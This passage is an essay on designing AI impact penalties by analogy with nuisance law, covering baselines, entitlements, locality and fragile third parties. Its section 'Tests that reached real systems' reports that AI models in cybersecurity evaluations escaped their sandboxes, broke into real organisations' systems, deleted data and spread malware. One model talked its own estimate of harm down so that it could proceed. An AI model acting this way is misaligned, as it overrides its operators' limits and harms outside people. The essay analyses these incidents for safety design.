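The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its good work, but it does so by removing every incentive to undo anything. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Attainable utility preservation makes this worse, because it also penalises gains. If the difference between a whole vase and a broken one counts as 0.5, opening the door adds a penalty of 0.5λ, and closing it adds another 0.5λ, because closing it saves a vase that would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

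The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the consequences of a task from the means of achieving it. The rescue was meant to keep the vase unbroken, so the agent should not undo that result. The open door was only a way of getting to the shop. A designer with a causal diagram of the situation could protect whatever follows from reaching the goal and let the agent undo the rest. Lindner and colleagues have a method only for tasks with a definite end, and they regard the general problem as unsolved.

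Doing nothing can also be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car judged against that crash would face no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

A similar gap appears in formal definitions of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, which need not be inaction, and leaves the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility, $d$, where utility is a number for how well things go for someone. An action causes a person's utility to be lower than the default when it causes an outcome $o$ instead of an alternative $o'$, and

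$$u(o) < d \le u(o')$$

The definition takes $d$ as given, and the paper acknowledges that choosing it is complicated. Property law can be read as a long series of attempts to settle $d$ for neighbours, though this parallel is an inference and neither definition depends on it.

### What the neighbour was entitled to

In *Bradford v Pickles*, a landowner named Pickles wanted the town of Bradford to buy him out. In 1892 he began to sink a shaft and drive a tunnel through his land, which threatened to permanently reduce the flow of springs that supplied the town. Bradford stood to lose a great deal compared with what it would have had if Pickles had done nothing. But the water seeped through his soil in no defined channel, and the town had no right to it until it arrived.

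Suppose the springs had yielded 100 units of water and Pickles's works would cut that to 40. If $d$ is 100, he harmed the town. If $d$ is the amount the town had a right to receive from under his land, it is 0, and he did no harm because 40 is not below 0. Once water had reached the town's springs, a statute protected it. Taking a small amount from the springs could then be a wrong, although diverting most of the supply upstream was not.

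The House of Lords reached a similar result about television in *Hunter v. Canary Wharf Ltd* (1997). A London tower nearly 250 metres high, clad in stainless steel, stood between a BBC transmitter and homes on the Isle of Dogs. Residents said it had spoiled their reception from 1989 until a new relay station and adjusted aerials solved the problem. Lord Goff accepted that television mattered a great deal, especially to people who were old, lonely or confined to bed. But the residents' claim in private nuisance failed because people may generally build on their own land even if the building blocks a neighbour's view, air or light. A nuisance usually involves something coming from the defendant's land, such as noise or fumes, and a building that only blocks a signal emits nothing.

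Lord Goff noted that a German court had decided the same way in 1983, in a case where a nine-storey hospital blocked a family's television signal. But Hedley (1997), in *Nuisance, dust and the right to good TV reception*, reports that a majority of the English judges suggested that interference with television might support a claim in other circumstances.

American courts have disagreed about whether a landowner may block a neighbour's sunlight. In Miami Beach, the Fontainebleau Hotel began a 14-storey extension that would shade the neighbouring Eden Roc's swimming pool and sunbathing areas from about two o'clock on winter afternoons. A trial judge halted construction on the principle that nobody may use property to injure someone else. The District Court of Appeal of Florida reversed the order in *Fountainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc* (1959). The judges explained that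 the principle protects only a neighbour's lawful rights, and that the Eden Roc had no right to sunlight from across the boundary. They held that because the building served a useful purpose, it didn't matter if its owners had chosen the location partly out of spite. They left any change to the rule to the city's planning laws.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin took a different view of sunlight in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah had built a house with solar collectors on the roof, and Richard Maretti then bought the plot to the south. Prah asked Maretti to move his planned house a few feet further away so that it would not shade the collectors, but they could not agree. The court held that blocking sunlight could be a private nuisance if it was unreasonable. Earlier judges had valued sunlight mainly for comfort and illumination and had wanted to encourage rapid building. The majority thought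 sunlight now mattered as a source of energy and the need for rapid building had eased. The court sent the case back, without deciding whether Prah should win, for evidence on matters such as the extent of his loss and the cost to Maretti of avoiding it.

These cases suggest two errors an agent could make if it measured harm only against inaction. Suppose an agent books the last table at a restaurant. Someone who calls a minute later loses a table they could have had if the agent had done nothing, but they had no right to it. An impact penalty that included other people's losses would count this loss. It would not count Steenberg's trespass across the Jacques' field, because the crossing left no lasting damage.

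### Who was there first

A starting-state baseline gives priority to whatever was there when the agent arrived, but judges have mostly declined to let the order of arrival decide a nuisance claim. Lord Goff stated in the House of Lords that "coming to the nuisance" is no defence, so a noisy factory cannot defeat a claim by showing that the neighbour moved in later. If it could, the first business to open on empty land could decide what all its future neighbours had to tolerate. The rule also makes courts cautious about recognising new kinds of nuisance. Lord Goff pointed out that if a building could be a nuisance simply because it blocked television signals, people who moved in afterwards could complain too.

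Being first did not decide the American sunlight cases either. The Fontainebleau was about a year older than the Eden Roc, but the Florida court based its decision on the lack of a right to light. In Wisconsin, Prah's house was the first in its development, but the trial judge thought Prah could have avoided the problem by placing it better. The state supreme court said his ability to avoid the harm was relevant but not conclusive.

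A benefit enjoyed for long enough can sometimes become a right. Under the English doctrine of ancient lights, a landowner who has received light across a neighbour's land for long enough, traditionally 20 years, may be entitled to keep it. American courts rejected the doctrine as unsuited to a developing country. Legislators can also choose to protect whoever came first. A later provision of the Wisconsin Statutes, *Obstruction of solar or wind energy system*, treats a structure as a private nuisance if someone builds it after a neighbour has installed a solar energy system and it interferes with that system. Prah would have had a much easier case under that provision.

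By the same reasoning, an agent that has visited a small museum's site every night for a year should not gain a right to continue. If the museum opens an online shop and the nightly visits begin to slow it down, the fact that the visits came first is a weak defense. A designer who resets the starting state every month would mistakenly grant that right, because the agent's own traffic would become part of the normal world.

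### Hazards nobody has dealt with

Both inaction baselines give an agent little or no reason to deal with a danger that was there before it arrived, because the imagined agent would leave it alone. A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent lasting damage, but that same reason leads it to take away the customer's sushi. English law sometimes requires people to act. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a local authority had laid a drainage pipe on the defendants' land without their consent, and had failed to fit a grating to keep out leaves. The defendants learned of the pipe and used it to drain their fields. In a heavy storm, leaves blocked the pipe and water flooded a neighbour's land. The defendants were liable even though they had not laid the pipe.

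In *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court restated the principle that an occupier "continues" a nuisance by failing to take reasonable steps to end it after learning of it, or after a careful occupier would have learned of it. An occupier who makes use of the nuisance's source "adopts" it. A judgment quoted in *Occupier Responsible for Nuisance in adopting it* treats owners who stay away, or who fail to notice something in plain view, no more leniently than careful ones.

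The duty also covers natural hazards. In *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979), earth fell towards houses from a steep mound owned by the Trust, a conservation charity. The Trust had known of the risk since 1968, but lawyers had advised that it was not liable for natural slides. *Leakey & Ors v National Trust* recounts that after the dry summer and wet autumn of 1976, Mrs Leakey noticed a large crack above her house and offered to pay half the cost of making the mound safe. The Trust refused, and the mound gave way a few weeks later. The Court of Appeal held that an occupier must do what is reasonable in all the circumstances.

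Which precautions are reasonable depends partly on who has to take them. Estates Gazette's report of another case lists the relevant factors as the foreseeable risk, the available precautions, their cost and the resources of both neighbours. In *Holbeck Hall Hotel Limited v Scarborough Borough Council* (2000), a cliff owned by the council collapsed, and the hotel above it had to be demolished. The council was not liable. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith stressed that the hazard had been thrust on the occupier, who had done nothing to create it. People who create a hazard are in a weaker position, because the claimant need not also prove that they knew, or should have known, of the danger in time to remove it.

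Suppose the agent collecting ticket prices finds an old script in the employee's account that sends the small museum's server a request every second. A penalty that compares effects with inaction would count stopping the script as a change, but would not penalize leaving it alone. The English cases suggest that the script should be stopped, since the employee controls the account and can stop it with a click. But the agent is not an occupier and may have no authority to alter the script, so it should tell the employee. If the agent uses the script's output to fill in its own table, it comes close to "adopting" the nuisance, as the farmland's owners did with the pipe. If the script is running on a stranger's computer, the agent has no control over it, and breaking in to stop it would be a new wrong.

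If the agent started the script itself an hour ago, it has much stronger reason to stop it. The stepwise baseline works worst in this case, because under it everything the agent has already set in motion counts as normal. One remedy would be for the agent to list whatever it starts, opens or borrows, and to stop, close or return each item before it finishes. The list would include the front door but not the rescued vase, so the agent would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt.

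### Do impact penalties need a list of entitlements?

If the baseline is what each person is entitled to, the gridworld puzzles become easy to solve. The customer is entitled to the sushi, so taking it is a loss to the customer. The owner is entitled to a whole vase, so the agent should leave the vase off the belt and shut the front door behind itself. The passenger is entitled to a dry seat, regardless of what would have happened in the imagined crash.

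These answers come out right because somebody supplied them. Turner and colleagues wanted to avoid side effects without specifying what counts as one, because designers often specify goals badly. A designer who must list the rights of every customer, owner and passenger seems to face the same problem. Lindner and colleagues' worry about hand-written value functions applies here too.

Much of the list of entitlements already exists. Land registers, contracts, statutes and computer permissions record who may do what, and people maintain them for reasons unrelated to AI. The designer also has to specify less about entitlements than about values. To leave a vase alone, an agent needs to know that it belongs to the neighbours, not whether they would rather lose it than the lamp.

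Computer permissions are a poor version of this list. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested agents in a simulated world of nine apps. Each agent could reach every app, and only the user's request indicated which ones it should change. In some versions of a task, text that the agent read suggested changing an app the task did not require, and nothing blocked the change. The permissions allowed far more than the user had asked for.

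Agents do not always respect entitlements, even when they have good information about them. In other versions, someone with no right to change the task tried to change it, and the agent already had the information it needed to refuse. For example, a contact emailed a different password from the one the user had chosen. Such messages made the 16 models fail an average of 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when these two hazards were combined with planted instructions and misleading errors, though disregard for entitlements explains only part of that drop.

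Legal records have gaps of a different kind. Justice Callow, dissenting in *Prah*, objected that buyers rely on public records to learn what they may do with their land, and that no record would have warned Maretti about the solar collectors. He also objected that the majority had created a claim "without any defined rights". The records would not have warned an agent either, and whether blocking the sunlight could count as a legal harm would have depended on whether the land was in Florida or Wisconsin.

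The objection therefore defeats the hope of a complete list, but a partial list is still worth having. A designer could combine it with an ordinary impact penalty:

$$\mathrm{Penalty} = \lambda_1 \max(e - u,\ 0) + \lambda_2 \max(b - u,\ 0)$$

Here $u$ is what a third party ends up with, $e$ is what they were entitled to, and $b$ is what they would have had if the agent had done nothing. Let λ₁ be 10 and λ₂ be 0.1. The penalty for diverting 60 of Bradford's 100 units before they reach the springs is 0.1 × 60 = 6, because $e$ is 0. The penalty for taking a single unit from the springs themselves, where $e$ and $b$ are both 100, is 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. The small unlawful loss is penalized more than the large lawful one, but the lawful loss still carries a penalty because few companies would want an agent that cut off a town's water whenever the law allowed it.

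The designer should apply the formula's first term only to shortfalls that the agent caused or that its user had a duty to prevent. This restriction comes from the duty to deal with hazards. Without it, if a third party already had less than they were entitled to before the agent arrived, the term would penalise the agent for somebody else's wrong and encourage it to intervene everywhere.

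## Should the same effect be judged differently in different places?

A penalty based on entitlements needs a figure for what each third party is entitled to. For a vase, that figure is the same wherever the vase is, but it is harder to set for noise, smells and delays, because people expect more of them in some places. English judges therefore consider the locality, meaning the character of the neighbourhood, when they decide whether an annoyance is a private nuisance.

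### Belgrave Square and Bermondsey

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879). According to isurv's *Sturges v Bridgman*, confectioners had used a pestle and mortar in their kitchen for more than 60 years when the doctor next door built a consulting room close to it and sued over the noise. The confectioners claimed that such long use had given them a right to make the noise. They lost because the noise had not been a nuisance until the consulting room was built. Lord Justice Thesiger said that what would be a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a smart London address, "would not necessarily be so in Bermondsey", where there were tanneries.

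According to the Law Gazette, Lord Leggatt defended the remark in *Fearn*, although it sounds snobbish. Thesiger was answering a barrister's hypothetical point about the tanneries, and did not mean that residents of richer districts deserve more protection. They may still get more, because few people build tanneries beside expensive houses.

The rule does not extend to physical damage to property, a limit that predates *Sturges*. In *St Helen's Smelting v Tipping* (1865), acid from a copper works had damaged trees on Tipping's country estate half a mile away, near the industrial town of St Helens in the north of England. The House of Lords unanimously upheld his award of about £361, even though six other copper works stood nearby. Lord Westbury said that the place matters in judging personal discomfort but not in judging material injury to property.

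The same noise keeps people awake in either place, but *The Locality Principle in Private Nuisance* (Steel, 2017) justifies treating it differently partly by how hard it is to keep quiet in each. Suppose the law allowed only 30 decibels of noise to reach any neighbour. On a remote farm, hardly anyone would notice the limit because the neighbours are so far away. In a crowded city, it might rule out ordinary household activities, so Bramwell's give and take has to allow more noise there. This reasoning also explains the exception for material damage, since neighbours would rarely gain from a general permission to damage each other's property.

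Steel admits that the argument doesn't explain why the rule requires people in an industrial district to tolerate more than people in an equally crowded residential one. The law also can't assume that they consented by living there, because many can't afford to move. Steel also argues that bad local habits shouldn't set the standard. If every factory in a district smells because none has taken a cheap precaution, a newcomer need not put up with the smell.

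### Racing beside a bungalow

A defendant who has been noisy for years may argue that the noise is now part of the neighbourhood. The UK Supreme Court case *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014) concerned a stadium and motocross track in rural Suffolk. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields bought a bungalow about 560 metres from the stadium in 2006 and soon complained of the noise. The trial judge found a nuisance. The Court of Appeal disagreed because racing had become an established feature of the area.

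The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Lord Neuberger accepted that the stadium and track were part of the locality, but only so far as their owners could run them without committing a nuisance. Otherwise, the owners would be relying on their own wrong to justify continuing it. He added that hardly any claim could succeed if the noise complained of helped to set the standard.

Steel objects that this test is circular. The court needs to know the character of the locality to decide whether the racing is a nuisance, but that character depends on how much of the racing is a nuisance. Lord Neuberger conceded some circularity and suggested that a court might have to go back and forth between the two questions. The trial judge had taken a more practical approach and looked at noise levels at other racing circuits around the country. Similarly, a designer can decide how much traffic a small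 museum's website should have to bear by looking at similar sites that the agent has never visited.

The racing also had planning permission, the local authority's consent to a use of land. Lord Neuberger held that permission does not normally help a defendant whose noise is a nuisance. It removes one legal bar to the activity, in the public interest, but does not take away the neighbours' private rights. The planning system would not compensate them for that loss. The terms of a permission can still be useful evidence. If the authority has decided that noise is acceptable after 8.30 in the morning, a court may use that as a starting point. An agent could likewise start from a hosting company's traffic limit, but the limit would not excuse overloading a small museum's server.

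Lord Neuberger also suggested an exception for cases where a neighbour changes how they use their land. If an activity becomes a nuisance only because of that change, the court might treat it as part of the neighbourhood, provided that it is lawful, reasonable and no worse than before. This could help the agent whose long-standing nightly visits begin to slow a museum's new online shop. Steel doubts that locality is the right basis for the exception, because a single activity does not establish a pattern of use just by being there first.

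### Weights that vary and weights that don't

The cases suggest a design, although none of the judges had software in mind. The designer could let the penalty for inconvenience depend on the context and keep the penalty for damage the same everywhere:

$$\mathrm{Penalty} = \sum_i \big(\lambda(c)\, a_i + \Lambda\, m_i\big), \qquad \lambda(c) \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

Here $a_i$ is the measurable inconvenience to third party $i$, such as seconds of delay, and $m_i$ is the damage to that person's property or data. The weight λ(c) depends on the context $c$ but never falls below a minimum, while Λ is fixed.

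Suppose a museum runs a data service for other people's programs and a booking page for families. An agent that sends requests rapidly would save its user 10 but impose 20 seconds of delay on others. If λ is 0.2 per second on the data service, where programs collect files overnight, the penalty is 4 and the agent goes fast. If λ is 1 per second on the booking page, the penalty is 20 and the agent slows down. Suppose the agent could also save 10 by deleting a record whose loss counts as 4. If Λ is 5 on both systems, the penalty is 20 on either one, so the agent leaves the record alone.

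The national museum's large server needed no such adjustment because the burst of requests did less harm there. Locality matters only when the measured effect is the same in two places and people have reason to accept more of it in one of them.

Some temporary effects belong in the fixed class too. Steel argues that extreme noise comes close to physical injury because it leaves the occupier with almost no use of the property. By analogy, taking a website offline for an evening should carry the fixed weight, even if the agent causes no loss of files.

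### Learning what a place expects

Somebody has to supply λ(c), and no designer can visit every place an agent will go. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed that a robot could learn some of what people want from the condition of the room it enters. If people have been walking through the room and the vase in their way is still whole, they have probably been taking care of it. The method compares possible preferences, θ, by how likely each would have been to produce the state the robot finds, $s_0$:

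$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h \to s_0} P(h \mid \theta)$$

The sum covers every history $h$ of human actions that could have ended in that state. Suppose a resident has crossed the room ten times, and someone indifferent to the vase would have had a 50% chance of breaking it each time. If the resident were indifferent, the chance of the vase surviving would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a careful resident would never have broken it, and the robot initially thought the resident was equally likely to care or not, the odds that the resident cares are now about a thousand to one.

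A vase in a corner that nobody could have reached provides no such evidence. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the robot broke such a vase. Their method also needed a model of how the environment works and what the person in it could do. Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the idea in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), using neural networks to learn skills for simulated robots.

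Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from how people behave and react. They argue that people often decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and that disapproval helps maintain local standards. They note that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should behave differently. This approach can cover conventions that can be broken without any physical effect, such as not telephoning a stranger at midnight.

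The two methods can fail in similar ways. A thing may have survived by luck, and people may not have complained because they never learned who was bothering them. Few of the cultural institutions in Weinberg's survey had been monitoring bot traffic, so an agent that looked for complaints would have found fewer than the burden warranted. The methods are more useful for learning that people want extra care than that they will accept less.

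### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also apply the right standard in the wrong place. Many cybersecurity exercises assign the agent to break into a computer, which would be a serious wrong outside the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

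Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a seventh. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

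| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model described the place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied data from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one organisation's system, then stopped | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
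| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had been wrong about where they were but had otherwise done what the exercise asked. By September, it had concluded that the models themselves were at fault, because they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

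The findings about Mythos 5 are the most troubling. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the test environment in about 45%, the same share as before.

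A mistake about locality can't fully explain that result, because correcting the mistake should have changed the behaviour. Telling Mythos 5 unambiguously that it had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The edited records could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and Anthropic used other models to classify most of the results, so comparisons between versions of the record are more reliable than the exact percentages.

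Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. Adding a record that showed a long-established business only reduced the share of reruns in which the model continued to engage the company's system from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share to 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

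The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected another test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that real people would suffer. They found similar results in models from other companies.

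### What to assume when unsure

For mild inconveniences, an agent can reasonably act on its best guess about where it is. The burst of requests in the earlier example saves the user 10 seconds and delays others by 20. If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that it has reached the data service rather than the booking page, the expected penalty is 20(0.2p + 1 − p), which is less than the 10 seconds saved when $p$ is above 0.625. If the guess is wrong, some families wait a little longer.

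The same calculation is dangerous for break-ins, because an agent can reduce its own penalty by lowering its estimate that the target is real. Suppose a break-in would gain 10 in the exercise and do 1,000 of harm if the target were real. An agent that trusted its own estimate would go ahead once it put the chance that the target was real below 1%. When Anthropic interrupted a rerun of Mythos 5 and asked for that chance, the model gave 5%, which makes the expected harm 50. When asked why it was then proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and revised it to 1 or 2%, or less. That revision cut the expected harm to 20 or below, though nothing about the target had changed.

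Training may make such estimates worse. Many of the environments Claude models train in are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases them towards concluding they are in one when they are unsure. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, but an agent with the same habit could do real damage if it mistook a real environment for a simulation.

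The safer rule is to assume that people and systems are real, and to apply the fixed weight Λ in full however confident the agent is that they are not. Evaluators can still test what a model is able to do if they list the systems that the exercise includes. Similarly, a shooting range is safe because someone with authority has marked it out and kept the public away, so visitors don't have to work out whether the people downrange are actors. The experiments on Opus 4.7 support this emphasis on permission.

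But listing the permitted systems at the start may not be enough. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of them immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. Separate software should therefore check each action against the list. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command did not work. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to give up without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target.

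### Neighbourhoods that already bear too much

A serious objection to the locality rule is that, by judging new nuisances against existing conditions, it can use past injustice to justify more. If people in a noisy district must tolerate more noise, the district attracts more noisy businesses, which lower the standard further. Bratspies (2022) argues that American communities are systematically either overburdened or "underburdened" by pollution, largely along racial and socio-economic lines, and that the overburdened ones bear pollution so that others can have clean air and water.

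Agents that learn from existing conditions could do the same. If bots have already made a small museum's website slow, an agent may infer that slowness is normal there and that a little more will not matter. The method of Shah and colleagues works best where people have had the power to arrange things as they like, but the museum cannot control other people's bots. An agent could also mistake traces of earlier wrongdoing for local custom. In the system it attacked, Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind.

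The best reply is that a single standard would also be unfair. A limit strict enough for a quiet village could make ordinary life unlawful in a crowded city, and that burden would fall mostly on the city's residents. Steel would therefore let the standard vary, but only above a basic level of protection that everyone receives. Some people may have to bear small extra burdens for the common good, just as some have neighbours with crying babies, but nobody should have to bear a very substantial burden without compensation because of where they live.

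That reply is convincing about grave burdens but less so about small ones that always fall on the same people. Agents' designers can do somewhat better, because they can choose the standard of comparison. Suppose pages on the small museum's site take four seconds to load, while those on similar sites take one, and an agent's visit would add half a second. That is an increase of an eighth over the site's current load time. But if the designers use similar sites as the standard, visitors are already waiting three seconds too long, and the agent should come back when the site is less busy.

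## Whose interests count, and what if many agents each do a little harm?

When we compare the small museum's website with similar sites, we treat the museum as a typical third party. Some third parties are much more fragile, and English judges have recently disagreed about how much consideration these parties deserve.

### Brown paper and falcons

In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), a tenant stored paper above a cellar that his landlords heated for their manufacturing. The heat dried out one kind of brown paper, which he sold by weight. It would not have harmed ordinary paper, and his workers were comfortable. The tenant lost his nuisance claim because someone who carries on "an exceptionally delicate trade" cannot complain of a lawful activity that would injure nothing else.

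The rule about sensitive uses in *Robinson* still stands, although *Network Rail v Morris* (2004) cast doubt on it. In that case, railway signalling equipment interfered with electric guitars in a recording studio. The studio lost because the railway could not have foreseen the problem, and Lord Justice Buxton suggested that foreseeability had replaced the older rule. The UK Supreme Court rejected that suggestion in *Fearn*.

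The Court of Appeal's *Thomas v Nicholas* (2026) concerned two brothers who bred falcons in Cornwall. The birds sell for £100,000 or more each, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Falcons* (2026). Falcons get used to regular noise, but sudden noises and strange shapes alarm them in the breeding season. In spring 2022 the brothers' neighbour, Mr Thomas, was building a barn close to the aviary and had let a scaffolding business operate there. A broken-down digger stood beside the aviary for three days with its bucket raised. Three falcons died. Thomas had known about the danger since late 2020, when he discussed it with one of the brothers. The trial judge awarded £258,500 for nuisance and negligence (carelessness that breaches a duty of care).

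The three appeal judges each reached a different conclusion. Lady Justice Whipple would have upheld the claims in both nuisance and negligence, reasoning that breeding livestock is an ordinary use of rural land even though the animals are sensitive at certain times of year. Lord Justice Moylan would have rejected both, because a claim in negligence would let the brothers avoid the limits of nuisance. Lord Justice Nugee's view decided the case. He rejected the nuisance claim because a raised digger bucket would not bother most people who farm or live on such land. But he upheld the negligence claim because Thomas's side knew the bucket could harm the falcons and could easily have left the digger elsewhere.

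Nugee added the limit that a duty of care should not stop people altogether from using their land in an ordinary way. It rules out a method that foreseeably harms a neighbour when another would work just as well. Sensitive people also keep some protection in nuisance. In *Emms v Polya* (1973), a playwright expected more quiet than an ordinary resident would, but he recovered damages because the building work next door was loud enough to disturb anyone.

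The law may change again. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court to hear appeal in falcon death negligence and nuisance case* reports that the Court of Appeal itself granted permission to appeal, which it rarely does.

Nugee's approach makes sense for AI agents, because an agent that planned for the most fragile museum website would never visit any of them. Suppose a polite visit does 0.05 units of harm to an ordinary museum's website, but 50 units to the one site in a thousand whose server is about to fail. If the agent can't tell which site is which, the expected harm is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 50, or about 0.1. The whole table of 300 museums is worth 100, or about 0.33 per entry, so the visit is worthwhile. If a notice on the site warns that the server is failing, the expected harm rises to 50, and the agent should leave a gap in the table or find the price elsewhere.

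Thomas's barrister objected that a landowner's duties would become an "ever-changing kaleidoscope", depending on what the owner knew about each neighbour. That worry is reasonable for a farmer, but software can easily keep notes on thousands of websites. A more serious problem is that a designer could reduce an agent's duties by limiting what it learns about the sites it uses. The agent should therefore at least read the notices and error messages that sites send it.

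### Whose options does the penalty protect?

Attainable utility preservation measures how an action affects the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent according to how well others can do after it has finished. When the agent's last action leads to a final state $s'$, its reward for that step is

$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

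Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor. Each $V$ is a value function giving the reward somebody else could expect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that it is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. Under this formula, a robot that locks a neighbour's vase in a cupboard loses reward if the neighbour wanted to use the vase, even though the robot could put it back at any time.

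In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time in a grid world with a single key. Each needed the key to make a box and lost a point for every step. In this version, the first agent received a share of the second agent's reward throughout, with α₁ set to 1.

| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
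| 0.011 to 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. The useful range is wide in this case because returning the key saves the second agent far more than the first agent loses.

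Caring a lot about one party can harm another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit runs through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. The acting agent walks round the garden when its coefficient for the owner is 1, but when the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version based only on the worst possible outcome for others, and another based on whoever would end up worst off. A further version penalises the agent for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for making them better off. This version is closest to nuisance law, which generally requires people to avoid harming their neighbours but doesn't require them to do favours.

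The main difficulty is finding out what other people value. The paper assumes the agent already has a set of possible value functions, and acknowledges that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. In the version that counts others' prospects only when the agent finishes, the agent may also have an incentive never to finish. Even so, the approach measures losses to the right people.

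### Who may complain?

A designer who gives each person a caring coefficient can set some coefficients to zero. English private nuisance law similarly excludes some people. In *Hunter v Canary Wharf*, residents brought claims about television reception and about dust from construction works. According to Estates Gazette's *Hunter v Canary Wharf Ltd*, the Court of Appeal had allowed people to sue if they had a substantial link with their home. The House of Lords reversed this and required a right to exclusive possession, which an owner or tenant normally has.

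A tenant can therefore sue over dust, but the tenant's children and lodger can't, even though they breathe the same air. Lord Goff doubted that judges could draw a clear line anywhere else, and asked whether an au pair or live-in nurse would also qualify. Lord Cooke, dissenting, would have let other residents sue. Because the tort protects land, damages for discomfort don't increase with the number of people in the house.

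An agent's designer has no good reason to copy this rule, because it limits who can sue, and people who can't sue can still be harmed. If an agent takes down a museum's booking page, it harms the families who can't book, even though they have no rights in the server. An outage that affects 3,000 families should also carry a larger penalty than one that affects three.

### Harm to the public

A nuisance is public when it is so widespread that no one person should be expected to stop it. Lord Justice Denning gave this explanation in *Attorney General v PYA Quarries* (1957), where dust and vibration from a quarry disturbed a whole neighbourhood. A public authority can then sue on everyone's behalf. A private person can usually sue only after suffering particular damage beyond what the general public has suffered.

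Harming many people separately does not amount to a public nuisance. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that a man who had posted 538 racially offensive packages to different people had not committed a public nuisance, because he had not injured the community as a whole. By analogy, an agent that sends an unwanted enquiry to each of 300 museums causes 300 separate annoyances, while one that jams an emergency telephone line interferes with something the public shares.

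American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance should apply. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute barred similar claims against pharmacies.

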